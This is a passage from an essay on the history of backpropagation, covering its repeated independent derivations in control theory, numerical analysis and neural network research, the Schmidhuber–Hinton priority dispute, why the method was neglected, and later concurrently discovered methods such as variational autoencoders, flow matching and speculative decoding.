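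The smooth curve is essential. Most early networks used units that jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold. The slope of such a unit is undefined at the jump and zero everywhere else, so the backward pass would give zero for *w*<sub>1</sub> however large the error was.

In a larger network a hidden unit usually feeds several others, and its slope is a sum with one term for each of them. Let *s*<sub>*i*</sub> be the slope of the loss with respect to the output of unit *i*, and let *d*<sub>*ij*</sub> be how steeply the output of unit *i* rises with the output of unit *j*. Then

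*s*<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s*<sub>*i*</sub> *d*<sub>*ij*</sub>,

where the sum covers every unit *i* that unit *j* feeds. The program goes through the units from last to first, calculates each slope once, and reuses it for everything further back.

The chain rule can also be applied by listing every path from a weight to the loss, multiplying the slopes along each path and adding up the results. This gives the same answer but is much slower. In a network with one output and ten hidden layers of 100 units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, each input has 10<sup>20</sup> paths to the output, while the hidden layers have only 90,000 connections between them. For this reason Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, rejects the claim that backpropagation is just the chain rule, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. He is right, because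 someone still had to work out how to reuse the slopes.

### The cost of a gradient

With two weights, backpropagation saves little computation. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in the mid-1980s to pronounce written English, had 18,629 weights. Getting its gradient by nudging each weight in turn would take 18,630 forward passes, one with the weights unchanged and one for each weight. Backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass.

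Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reports that the psychologist David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams said the two passes had the same computational complexity. The backward pass does need more multiplications. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication on the way forward and two on the way back, one to pass the slope on and one to get the weight's own slope. The whole gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, roughly a six-thousandth of what nudging requires. If a forward pass took one second, each update of the weights would take more than five hours with nudging and about three seconds with backpropagation.

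The same saving applies outside neural networks. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, considers any calculation that a program builds from elementary operations and that ends in a single number. Computing its gradient takes at most a fixed multiple of the work of the calculation itself, however many inputs there are. If the calculation uses only additions and multiplications, that multiple is three, measured in multiplications. Numerical analysts call the general method reverse-mode differentiation, and *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of the subject, describes backpropagation as essentially equivalent to it.

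To be efficient, the method needs a calculation that ends in one number, as a loss does, because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of outputs. It also takes memory, since the program must keep intermediate results such as the 0.731 until the backward pass needs them. Many people who would have benefited from the method didn't know that gradients could be computed with so little work. As late as 1982 the optimisation specialist Philip Wolfe was correcting what he called a common misconception, that computing the gradient of a function of *n* variables takes about *n* + 1 times as much work as computing the function. Wolfe put the usual ratio at 1.5.

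### The same calculation in continuous time

Control theorists came to the backward pass through a different problem, which was how to steer something over a period of time so that it ends up where it should. The state *x*(*t*), say the position and velocity of a rocket, changes at a rate *f*(*x*, *u*) that depends on the controls *u*(*t*). A cost *J* depends on the state at the final time *T*. The costate λ(*t*) is the slope of that final cost with respect to the state at time *t*. Its value at *T* comes straight from the cost, and its earlier values follow from the costate equation,

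dλ/d*t* = −(∂*f*/∂*x*)<sup>⊤</sup> λ,

which one solves backwards from *T*. Here ∂*f*/∂*x* is the table of slopes of each rate of change with respect to each part of the state, and ⊤ means swapping its rows and columns. The slope of the cost with respect to the controls at any moment is (∂*f*/∂*u*)<sup>⊤</sup> λ(*t*).

Suppose friction slows a car by 10 percent of its speed per second and the throttle adds speed at a rate *u*, so that d*v*/d*t* = −0.1*v* + *u*. The driver wants to reach a certain speed after ten seconds. If the quantity to be minimized is half the squared difference between the final speed and the target, the costate at the end is the final speed minus the target, just as the first slope in the worked example was the error. The costate is multiplied by e<sup>−0.1</sup> for each second back in time. At the start it is 37 percent of its final value, because friction removes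 most of the effect of an early push. One backward calculation therefore gives the effect of the throttle at every moment.

Cutting time into short steps of length Δ makes the match with a neural network exact. The state after each step is *x*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *x*<sub>*k*</sub> + Δ*f*(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>, *u*<sub>*k*</sub>), and the costate equation becomes

λ<sub>*k*</sub> = λ<sub>*k*+1</sub> + Δ(∂*f*/∂*x*)<sup>⊤</sup> λ<sub>*k*+1</sub>.

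Each time step is now a layer, the controls are the weights, and the formula carries slopes back one layer at a time.

Griewank traces the continuous form to Lev Pontryagin, the Soviet mathematician whose school developed much of optimal control theory in the 1950s. Pontryagin's principle gives a condition that the best controls must meet. Training a network only requires a way to improve poor controls slightly, over and over. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson provided such a method for control problems in 1960 and 1961.

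### The derivations in order

The table gives the year of derivation where someone has reported it, and otherwise the year of publication.

| Who and when | Problem | What they wrote down | For neural networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Kelley, 1960 | Best flight paths for aircraft and rockets | Gradient of the final cost by a backward calculation | No |
| Arthur Bryson, 1961 | Allocating resources over several stages | Gradient method for processes with many stages | No |
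| Stuart Dreyfus, 1961–62 | The same kind of control problem | Shorter derivation from the chain rule alone | No |
| Ostrovskii and colleagues, about 1965, published 1971 | Models of chemical processes | Reverse-mode differentiation | No |
| Shun-ichi Amari, 1967 | Sorting patterns into classes | Gradient descent through several layers | Yes, with a small simulation |
| Seppo Linnainmaa, 1970 | Build-up of rounding errors | Reverse mode for any sequence of elementary operations, with Fortran code | No |
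| Alexander Galushkin, from 1970 | Learning in nonlinear systems | Gradient-descent training; use of a full backward pass uncertain | Yes |
| Paul Werbos, 1971–82 | A model of intelligence, then political forecasting | "Dynamic feedback", a general backward method | Proposed about 1971, in print 1982 |
| Bert Speelpenning, 1980 | Generating derivative code automatically | A program that derives the backward calculation | No |
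| David Rumelhart, 1982; with Hinton and Williams, 1986 | Training hidden units | The "generalised delta rule" | Yes, with many experiments |
| David Parker, 1982–85 | Training multilayer networks | A method very similar to Rumelhart's | Yes |
| Yann LeCun, 1985 | Training networks of threshold units | A related backward scheme | Yes |
| Andreas Griewank, 1987 | Whether any function has an expensive gradient | Reverse-mode differentiation | No |

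The entries from the early 1960s have a better claim to be backpropagation than their subject, optimal control, suggests. *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) showed that joining all the training examples into a single large network, with one output component per example, turns training into a standard control problem with discrete steps, to which the formulas Kelley and Bryson had already published apply. *On derivation of MLP backpropagation from the Kelley-Bryson optimal-control gradient formula* (Mizutani, Dreyfus and Nishio, 2000) called backpropagation a simplified version of the older formula. Dreyfus had an obvious personal interest in this conclusion, but the algebra supports it.

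Schmidhuber counts Kelley's work only as a precursor. He argues that the methods of the 1960s passed slopes from each stage to the one before it, without handling links that skip a stage or saving work where connections are missing. In an earlier account, *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), he allowed that such refinements may have seemed obvious to the people involved. The objection matters little for ordinary layered networks like NETtalk, which have no links that skip a layer. It matters more for irregular networks and for a single program meant to handle any calculation.

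Amari worked directly on neural networks. With a student, Saito, he trained a five-layer network with two trainable layers of weights, and it learned to separate classes that no single layer could. Schmidhuber credits him with gradient descent in deep networks but not with the efficient backward pass. In a network with only two trainable layers, each weight has few paths to the output, so a backward pass would have avoided less repeated work.

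A computer rounds the result of every operation, and Linnainmaa wanted to know how much all those small errors change the final answer. If the rounding error at step *i* is δ<sub>*i*</sub>, the total effect is approximately Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub> δ<sub>*i*</sub>, where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the slope of the answer with respect to the result of that step. These are the slopes in the worked example, where the slope for *h* was 0.924, so an error of 0.001 in *h* would change the loss by about 0.0009. Linnainmaa calculated all the slopes in one sweep from the last operation to the first. According to Griewank, he had the idea on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He included it in his 1970 master's thesis at Helsinki and published some of it in English in 1976, without promoting it as an efficient way to compute gradients.

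Griewank also reports that Ostrovskii discovered the method and used it on chemical processes about five years before Linnainmaa, which would make Linnainmaa only the first to write it down.

Werbos's dates are harder to establish. He says that in 1971 and 1972, as a doctoral student at Harvard, he circulated papers containing a version of backpropagation for neural networks. His committee would not accept that topic, and his 1974 thesis used the method to fit a model of nationalism and social communications. Schmidhuber finds only a preliminary discussion of neural networks in the thesis and dates the first proper application to a conference paper that Werbos gave in 1981 and published in 1982. The earlier date rests mostly on Werbos's memory, but there is one witness, Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer whom Werbos had approached at the time. Minsky told Olazaran that he knew Werbos had thought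 of the idea, and called it trivial. He had no wish to flatter Werbos, but he was speaking almost twenty years later and needed prompting for Werbos's name.

Rumelhart started from a rule that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had devised around 1960 for networks with a single layer of trainable weights. It changes each weight in proportion to the output error times the weight's input. In the worked example this is the slope for *w*<sub>2</sub>, 0.462 × 0.731. The rule gives no answer for *w*<sub>1</sub>, because the hidden unit has no target output. Rumelhart first treated all the units as linear, worked out the derivatives, and then put sigmoids back in. He recognised the result as gradient descent only afterwards.

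### Who could have learned from whom

The thirteen rows may not all be independent derivations. Dreyfus simplified a method he knew from control theory. Kelley and Bryson worked on similar problems in the same field within a year of each other, so the cautious choice is to count all three as one. The same caution applies to Hachtel and colleagues, who used reverse-mode gradients to optimise electronic circuits but derived them from the costate equation, which comes from control theory.

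Linnainmaa has the strongest case for independent discovery. He had joined the first computer science class at Helsinki in 1967, was not particularly interested in optimisation, and was working on a problem unrelated to control or learning. Ostrovskii's case is less clear, because chemical engineers who optimise processes work close to control theory, and he was in the country where Pontryagin's school had developed it.

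Werbos also knew control theory. He had studied it as a minor subject and cited related work from it in his thesis, and his committee included Yu-Chi Ho, who wrote a standard control theory textbook with Bryson. Werbos later said that he could have derived his method as an extension of control theory but found it easier to prove directly. He said the inspiration came from Freud's idea that emotional energy flows back along associations, which he tried to put into equations. He probably did make the step to neural networks himself, but he already knew closely related mathematics.

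Griewank's own rediscovery in 1987 is credible because he presents himself as a latecomer and gains no priority from it. But he had a hint. A colleague, Jorge Moré, had challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself. Moré was assuming that gradients usually take little computation, which is a large part of the answer. Speelpenning also started from a problem someone else gave him. Bill Gear had asked him to generate efficient derivative code automatically for a class of differential equations, and he reached the method through techniques for making compiled programs faster.

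Rumelhart had certainly read some of his predecessors. In 1962 Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks called perceptrons, described a "back-propagating error correction procedure", which used rules of thumb to send errors from the output units back towards the hidden ones. Rumelhart knew about this attempt and thought it unprincipled. Rosenblatt had already published the goal, the idea of sending errors backwards, and almost the name, but he lacked the correct formula.

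Werbos suspected that Rumelhart's group had got the formula from him as well. He told Olazaran that he had once met a stranger at a party near Harvard who had heard of "continuous feedback", which gave every derivative in a single pass. He also pointed to Charles Smith, who had turned down his proposal to apply the method to neural networks at MIT, reviewed the 1981 paper, and then moved to a foundation that helped fund Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart flatly denied it and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after publication. Olazaran left the matter as an allegation. Smith had an opportunity to pass the method on, but nobody has produced evidence that he did, and Rumelhart's path from the Widrow–Hoff rule explains his result well enough without it. Even a rumour that one pass could give all the derivatives would count as leakage, though, and after so many years nobody can rule one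 out.

Parker and LeCun appear to have worked independently of Rumelhart and of each other. Olazaran found no open dispute among the three. Rumelhart believed that Parker had started by 1982, and thought Parker's method was closer to his own than LeCun's was. In 1988 LeCun wrote that some algorithms in the control literature resembled backpropagation so closely that one could credit Pontryagin with it.

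### Why several derivations fell in the early 1980s

Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun worked on a problem that Minsky and Seymour Papert had posed in 1969 in *Perceptrons*. In that book, Minsky and Papert criticized networks with a single layer of trainable weights and guessed that extending the approach to many layers would be sterile. Olazaran argues that because they attacked the field so thoroughly, later researchers knew exactly what they had to solve. Rumelhart read the book and wondered why one couldn't train more than one layer.

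But the book had been out for more than a decade by then, so it alone can't explain the timing. Interest in neural networks was returning around 1980, for reasons largely unrelated to this algorithm. Hinton and Sejnowski's Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching units, then showed that hidden units could be trained by another method, which Olazaran thinks encouraged people to try other designs. The Boltzmann machine also used the sigmoid, so a smooth function was already in use. Computing had become about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, by Schmidhuber's estimate, although Papert maintained that the published experiments were small enough for the machines of 1970.

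A separate cluster of derivations appeared in numerical computing at about the same time. Speelpenning's thesis came out in 1980. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen published a version for rational functions in 1983. Kim, Nesterov and colleagues published a more general one in 1984, and Griewank followed in 1987. The revival of neural networks cannot explain these. Perhaps by then enough people were writing programs that were too long to differentiate by hand and had too many inputs to vary one at a time.

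In both clusters, someone had stated the problem clearly before anyone solved it. That fits Simon's lunchtime experiment, in which colleagues found Planck's formula within minutes of hearing the right question. Derivations that follow a clearly stated problem are independent of one another, but they are weak evidence that people would come up with the question on their own.

### Schmidhuber's account of priority and Hinton's reply

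For more than a decade, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directs a Swiss AI laboratory, has argued about who deserves credit. He acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, since his histories feature his own team's work prominently. He credits Linnainmaa with first publishing the modern method of backpropagation and Werbos with first applying it to neural networks. He regards the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams as an experimental study of a known method. His *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* attacked a review of deep learning by LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton for citing the reviewers' own papers on backpropagation but not its inventors.

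The dispute peaked in April 2020, when Schmidhuber posted a long critique of the announcement of Hinton's Honda Prize, which he said credited Hinton with other people's inventions, including backpropagation. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* quotes Hinton's reply: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." Hinton said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his two co-authors had missed their predecessors because they did not know the history. He claimed credit for showing clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations (useful features in the hidden units), and said that this had made it popular.

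The two men hardly disagree about what happened. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams called their procedure new in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, which was wrong but understandable if they hadn't found the earlier work. Schmidhuber's better complaint is that people who reinvent something must say so once they find out, and that there was no such excuse for surveys written decades later. This is a fair point about credit, but it doesn't affect whether Rumelhart derived the method independently.

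Schmidhuber is less convincing on where the history begins. In 2014 he used the word "backpropagation" for the methods of Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus and described them as already efficient. By 2022 he was calling Kelley a precursor and Linnainmaa the first to publish backpropagation proper. Both usages are defensible. Werbos (1988) had already complained that people were arguing about backpropagation while meaning different things by it. The history starts with control theory if the word means the backward pass itself, with Linnainmaa or Ostrovskii if it means a method for arbitrary calculations, and with Werbos if it must involve neural networks.

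### How many independent derivations

Under a strict definition, someone derived backpropagation if they worked out how to compute the slopes for all the weights of a multilayer neural network, including the hidden ones, in one backward pass, and intended the method for neural networks. Werbos, Rumelhart and Parker meet this definition. LeCun probably does too, but his case is less certain because his scheme differed more from the others. The 1986 paper doesn't count as a separate derivation because it presented what Rumelhart had found in 1982.

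A loose definition includes any method that passes slopes backwards through a calculation, whatever its purpose. This adds the control theorists as one group, then Ostrovskii, Linnainmaa, Speelpenning and Griewank, for a total of nine, counting LeCun. Leaving out Werbos and Ostrovskii, who may have drawn too much on control theory, reduces the total to seven. Counting Kelley and Bryson separately and adding Amari, Galushkin, Baur and Strassen, and the group of Kim and Nesterov would raise it from nine to fourteen, but the evidence for either independence or equivalence is weaker in each of those cases.

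Researchers derived backpropagation nine times between 1960 and 1987, or about once every three years. That pace is a poor guide to the rediscovery rate, because it covers all of applied mathematics and most of the nine derivations had purposes other than training a neural network. Within neural network research, solutions took much longer to appear. Rosenblatt described the problem of training hidden units in 1962. Werbos had a solution about nine years later, by his own account, and Rumelhart found the next one twenty years after Rosenblatt's description.

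## Why backpropagation was missed and ignored for decades

In the early 1960s three American research groups tried to train networks with more than one adjustable layer of weights, and all three failed. Rosenblatt led one at Cornell, Widrow and Hoff ran another at Stanford University, and Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson belonged to a third at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). The groups knew they lacked a general rule for teaching the intermediate units. A 1961 review quoted by Olazaran called multilayer networks the most attractive way around the limits of a single layer, but said nobody had such a rule. The groups' failures are evidence that the method was hard to find.

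### Heuristic error signals and step functions

Rosenblatt usually wired the first layer of connections at random, left it fixed and trained only the second. Hidden units have no target outputs, so his back-propagating procedure of 1962 had to guess their errors. When the output layer failed to correct a mistake quickly, the procedure sent error signals back to the hidden units, whose connections then changed with some probability. If that probability was high, learning got worse, because the hidden units kept changing while the output layer was still adjusting to their earlier behaviour. Rosenblatt got better results by slowing changes to the first layer, but he had no way to calculate how much each connection had contributed to the error.

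Widrow and Hoff came closer. Their basic unit, the adaline, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. They trained it by gradient descent, which worked because they measured the error on the total rather than on the output. In their larger machine, the madaline, several adalines voted on the answer. If the majority was wrong, the training rule adjusted the wrong voters whose totals were nearest zero. This required the votes to be combined in a known, fixed way, and they had no general rule for training a network whose second layer could change too. In 1962 Widrow reported some success with a trial-and-error procedure on a network with three hidden units and one output. He later told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

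The step function kept them from extending gradient descent to the hidden layer. Suppose the earlier network with one hidden unit has an input of 2, a target of 1, *w*<sub>1</sub> = −0.5 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = 1. The total into the hidden unit is −1. A step function outputs 0 below zero and 1 above it, so the network outputs 0 and the loss is 0.5. Any positive *w*<sub>1</sub> would switch the unit on and bring the loss to zero. But raising *w*<sub>1</sub> to −0.4 or −0.1 doesn't change the loss, so the slope is zero and gradient descent doesn't change the weight.

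With a sigmoid, the slope is −0.287 and the training program raises *w*<sub>1</sub>. The table shows what happens as *k* increases in σ(*ka*), making the curve steeper and closer to a step.

| Hidden unit | Its output | Its steepness | Slope of the loss with respect to *w*<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, *k* = 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | −0.287 |
| Sigmoid, *k* = 5 | 0.007 | 0.033 | −0.066 |
| Sigmoid, *k* = 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | −0.0009 |
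| Step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 1990 Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that backpropagation had not occurred to anyone in the field in the 1960s largely because researchers worked almost entirely with hard thresholds. Smooth units were already known, since Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a section on perceptrons with continuous outputs. But none of the three groups combined smooth hidden units with Widrow's gradient descent.

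By the mid-1960s the two Stanford groups had found more rewarding work. Widrow's single-unit rule worked very well in adaptive antennas, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines. SRI hired Bertram Raphael, a student of Minsky's, to teach its researchers LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. The researchers then built a mobile robot. These were sensible decisions, but they took some of the best-placed people off the problem of training multilayer networks.

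### Werbos at Harvard and after

Most of the evidence about how people received Werbos's method comes from Werbos himself, who told the story to Olazaran, again in 1993, and again in 2021, and his accounts differ. In Mind Matters News' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), he recalled showing Yu-Chi Ho the exact algorithm in 1970 or 1971 and hearing that it would never work "in a million years". In the 1993 version, Werbos had spent three months of a computer course on another topic, failed, and asked to submit the algorithm instead. Ho told him to take an incomplete and prove some theorems first. Ho may have been wary of the late change of topic without judging the algorithm itself. Werbos also said in 1993 that Ho was on his thesis committee, but in 2021 he said that Ho was not.

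The committee first told Werbos that the work was too complicated and that he needed the support of someone reputable. By his 1993 account, he tried Stephen Grossberg, a neural network theorist, who replied that the work was either already done or wrong. Werbos then reduced it to a 20-page paper on training multilayer networks. He told Olazaran that a Harvard scientist he respected then agreed that it would work but said it was not enough for a doctorate. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, helped him by offering a forecasting problem that earlier students had failed to solve. The 1993 account mentions ten such students, and the 2021 account mentions dozens.

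Werbos also took the idea to Minsky. Werbos told Olazaran that Minsky found it unpromising and objected that every neural modeller accepted Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 model, in which neurons are either on or off. Werbos answered with textbook recordings in which the firing varied continuously. In Mind Matters News' *Paul Werbos* (2021), he added that Minsky feared neuroscientists would laugh at an outsider who contradicted them. Minsky, however, told Olazaran that he had not considered the method practical, because it typically needs 100,000 repetitions and such procedures usually get stuck. Both reasons may have played a part, but Minsky was describing his own thinking, while Werbos was reporting Minsky's fears half a century later.

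After Harvard, the method kept ending up where neural network researchers would not look. Werbos built it into statistical software at MIT, and says it was first published in the software's manual. In 1975 he gave his thesis, *Beyond Regression*, to Laveen Kanal, an expert on pattern recognition. Kanal later admitted that it had disappeared under other papers on his desk, and wondered whether he would have read it if the title had mentioned neural networks. This is one of the few episodes that someone other than Werbos has confirmed.

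Werbos blamed politics for the next delays. He used the method in a Defense Department study, which showed that an official model was almost useless at forecasting conflict. He said that officials then kept the full report out of the department's document system. A journal published a version in 1978 but, to save space, left out the appendix that explained the method. At the Energy Department he applied the method to a model of the natural gas market, and the results were embarrassing enough that he could not publish them until 1988. If he is right, officials were trying to hide bad news about their models, and they hid the algorithm as a side effect.

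One refusal, however, was about Werbos himself. In the Mind Matters News interview, he said that his boss at the Energy Department told him in 1980 that he had the right idea but was not the right person. He had earlier told Olazaran that Charles Smith, whom Olazaran places at MIT in 1981, said nearly the same thing. Both accounts may well describe one conversation, to which Werbos or Olazaran gave a different place and date.

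### Rumelhart's doubts and Hinton's preference for Boltzmann machines

Rumelhart was in a far better position than Werbos because his colleagues were looking for a way to train hidden units, but he also put backpropagation aside. In a 1995 interview, he recalled that for a meeting in 1983 he had prepared slides on both backpropagation and competitive learning, in which units compete to respond to each input. At the last minute he chose to talk about competitive learning. Backpropagation needed more than a thousand steps to learn anything, and Hinton expected it to get stuck. In a model of how children learn past tenses, Rumelhart and James McClelland avoided hidden layers by designing the input features by hand.

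Hinton said in 1995 that his first objection to backpropagation came from Rosenblatt's book. If all the hidden units start with the same weights, they all receive the same correction and stay identical. Random starting weights solve this. His second objection was that gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve, although a better set exists further away. He lost interest after he tried and failed to use backpropagation to produce an obscure effect, in which a network quickly relearns something it has partly lost.

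Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, whose learning rule he found much more beautiful. The rule compares how often two units are on together when the network is shown data and when it runs freely, and changes the weight between them in proportion to the difference. Both frequencies are estimated from random samples, and the difference is often small. If two units are on together about half the time, 100 independent samples give each frequency a standard error of 0.05 and the difference a standard error of 0.07. Reducing the error in the difference to 0.01 takes 5,000 samples for each frequency, and the network needs new estimates whenever its weights change. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton called Boltzmann machines "a great idea that never worked that well".

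After more than a year of trying to improve them, Hinton went back to backpropagation and asked his students to program it. They refused, telling him that neurons send each other bits, so units that exchange real numbers were ridiculous. Hinton wrote the program himself over a weekend and nearly gave up again after the first test. The network had to copy a signal from one of eight inputs to the matching output through only three hidden units. With on-off units, the only solution is to give each input its own three-digit binary code. Hinton looked for those codes, didn't find them, and concluded that the method had failed. Then he checked the error and found that it was zero, because the network had solved the problem using values between on and off.

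These stories are also recollections, told about a decade later by people who could by then laugh at themselves. They are more believable because they are unflattering, but people tend to embellish a good anecdote as they retell it. By Terrence Sejnowski's account of the same period, trying the method was enough to see its value. Rumelhart showed him backpropagation in 1983, and he soon found it about ten times as fast as the Boltzmann machine, which he had helped to invent.

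### Minsky's later verdict

Publication in 1986 did not change Minsky's mind. In a 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, he and Papert wrote that backpropagation was only a way to compute a gradient and that such methods usually deteriorate as problems get larger. They picked out a small network that Rumelhart's group had trained to detect an odd number of 1s among four inputs. The group had shown it each of the sixteen possible inputs 2,825 times. Rumelhart and his co-authors counted this as a success, but Minsky and Papert said they could not tell whether the result was good or bad. Papert told Olazaran that everybody had known about such methods for years and nobody had been paying attention.

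Minsky was partly right to call the idea trivial, because the derivation is short once someone has smooth units and a loss. But three groups that badly wanted the result had missed it, and Minsky and Papert had some reason to play it down after their pessimistic guess in 1969. Minsky was wrong about its practical value. Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported that NETtalk reached 95 percent accuracy on its training words after 50,000 training cycles, and 78 percent on new text. Backpropagation now trains the largest language models. Minsky and Papert's fairest point was that in 1988 nobody had a theory of which problems the method could solve, so anyone who expected it to keep working on much larger problems was guessing.

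### Which obstacles would return

The all-or-none picture of the neuron explains much of why backpropagation was missed. It appears in Werbos's story about Minsky and in Hinton's story about his students, and according to Widrow, Rosenblatt defended his random first layer by saying that the retina is wired that way. The all-or-none picture does not explain Widrow's own case, because he said he was doing engineering, not trying to model nature. His background may have mattered more. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bernard Widrow* (2013), he describes his doctoral thesis on the noise from rounding continuous signals to discrete levels. Werbos blamed a wider prejudice, telling Mind Matters News that people thought only ones and zeros were scientific. This obstacle looks the least likely to return. Neurons still fire in spikes, but programmers now routinely compute with real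 numbers and would have little reason to rule them out.

Fear of local minima is a better candidate, because it is plausible and does not depend on any mistake about the brain. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh interviewer that people believed for many years that networks would get stuck in local minima, but did not test it. They could have taken a network that had stopped improving and checked whether the loss rose in every direction, or whether the network was on a plateau or at a point where some direction still led down. He thinks critics also wanted a guarantee of finding the answer, like the one Rosenblatt had proved for a single layer. Backpropagation had no such guarantee, but it found pretty good solutions. Someone who had forgotten all of modern machine learning could easily make the same argument today, though they could also test it in an afternoon if they thought it was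 worth testing.

The distance between control theory and AI would probably still cause trouble, since most specialists know little about the open problems of other fields. But bringing the fields together might not have been enough, because Ho knew control theory well and, if Werbos remembers correctly, still did not believe the method would recognise characters.

Reputation also decided who was taken seriously. When Hinton was a doctoral student in Edinburgh in the 1970s, nearly everyone told him that Minsky and Papert had proved neural networks were nonsense. His supervisor kept trying to talk him out of working on them, and Hinton kept asking for another six months. He told the University of Edinburgh interviewer that he survived only because his father and his supervisor were both Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. A forgotten method would not start with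 a bad reputation, but a banned one would have a worse reputation than neural networks ever did.

It is tempting to put the rest down to bad luck, such as a cluttered desk, a page limit or a last-minute choice of slides. Luck matters most when few people are involved. Suppose that each person who meets a neglected idea has a one-in-five chance of pursuing it. With four such people, the chance that none of them does is 41 percent, and with forty it is about 0.01 percent. But this assumes that they decide independently. If there is a 30 percent chance that the whole field shares a belief that rules the idea out, the chance of neglect stays above 30 percent however many people there are. Rumelhart, Hinton and Minsky all worried about local minima, so the real history looks more like the second calculation. (Slow computers also discouraged people, and made it harder to find out that the worry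 was exaggerated.)

### How much one case can establish

Researchers in several fields derived the backward pass easily and repeatedly, but very few people saw what it could do for neural networks. The derivation was easy mainly for people like control engineers and numerical analysts, whose calculations were already smooth. Widrow had gradient descent and a network with hidden units, but he did not think to question an assumption about the units, and that stopped him. The number of derivations therefore makes even deriving the backward pass look easier than it was for the people who needed it most.

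The case is much weaker evidence of how long neglect usually lasts. Backpropagation is famous partly because it was neglected for so long, so it may be an extreme example. On the other hand, an equally good method that was ignored and never recovered would be missing from the historical record, so neglect could also typically last longer. The delay varied widely even within this case. About fifteen years passed between Werbos's first version and the 1986 paper that made the method popular, but only four between Rumelhart's derivation and that paper. Rumelhart had funding, a reading group and a colleague who was frustrated with Boltzmann machines.

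## Other machine learning ideas found more than once

Few machine learning methods waited as long for recognition as backpropagation. Several later methods were each developed by two or more teams within months of each other and were used right away. A few older results were neglected and reappeared decades later under new names. In other cases, people still disagree about whether the earlier and later ideas are the same.

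Matching formulas can't settle that argument, because an old paper may contain a formula with no hint of its later use. For lost methods, a more useful test is whether a competent engineer with only one of the two papers could build what the other describes without another new idea. The test is rough, since people will disagree about what counts as a new idea, but it separates most of the cases below.

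### Papers that appeared within months of each other

The variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an image into a few random numbers and to rebuild the image from them. After training, it can turn fresh random numbers into new images. Training it by backpropagation is difficult because a random draw has no slope, so the program draws the randomness separately. If the network outputs a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5, the program draws a standard random number, say 1.2, and uses 2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.6. With the 1.2 held fixed, the slope of the result is 1 with respect to the mean and 1.2 with respect to the spread, so backpropagation can continue.

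Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted this method in December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind, an AI company in London, posted it less than four weeks later. Kingma and Welling later added a note that the DeepMind team had worked independently, and the short gap would have left very little time to copy the idea, run the experiments and write a paper. The trick for handling randomness was older. Starting in the late 1970s, Yu-Chi Ho developed a way to differentiate simulations of factories and queues by holding their random numbers fixed.

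In the autumn of 2022, three teams each found a simpler way to train image generators. For example, if a noise value of −1 changes at a steady speed into a pixel value of 3 over one unit of time, it reaches 0 after a quarter of that time, and its speed is 4. The network receives the value 0 and the time 0.25, and learns to predict the speed, averaged over all the pairs of noise and image that pass through that point. To make an image, the program starts from noise and changes the pixel values at the predicted speeds.

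A team at the University of Texas called this rectified flow, Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden at New York University called it stochastic interpolants, and Yaron Lipman and colleagues, mostly at Meta, called it flow matching. Their papers appeared between early September and early October, and all three teams submitted to ICLR, whose deadline was in late September. Each team must have had most of its results before it could read the others'. The teams prefer different paths from noise to image, but an engineer who had any one of the papers could derive the others' basic training rule by changing the path. Lipman and colleagues cite the other two papers as concurrent work. Huang excluded pairs that cite each other from his ICLR count, so it would have left out at least part of this case.

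Speculative decoding makes a large language model generate text faster. A model normally produces one token (a word or piece of a word) per run. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together in about the time it takes to write one. The hard part is accepting or rejecting the guesses so that the final text has exactly the probabilities the large model would have given it.

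Suppose the large model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The program keeps a guess of "cat" with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent, so "cat" comes out 60 percent of the time. It keeps every guess of "dog" and replaces every rejected "cat" with "dog", so "dog" comes out the other 40 percent of the time. With an 80 percent chance of accepting each guess and five guesses at a time, one run of the large model yields (1 − 0.8<sup>6</sup>)/0.2, or about 3.7 tokens on average.

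*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), published from Google Research in November, presents this rule and reports speedups of two to three times on a model with 11 billion weights. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), published from DeepMind the following February, presents the same rule with the letters *p* and *q* swapped, and reports speedups of 2 to 2.5 times on a model with 70 billion weights. Chen and colleagues call the overlap a coincidence and describe their work as concurrent and independent.

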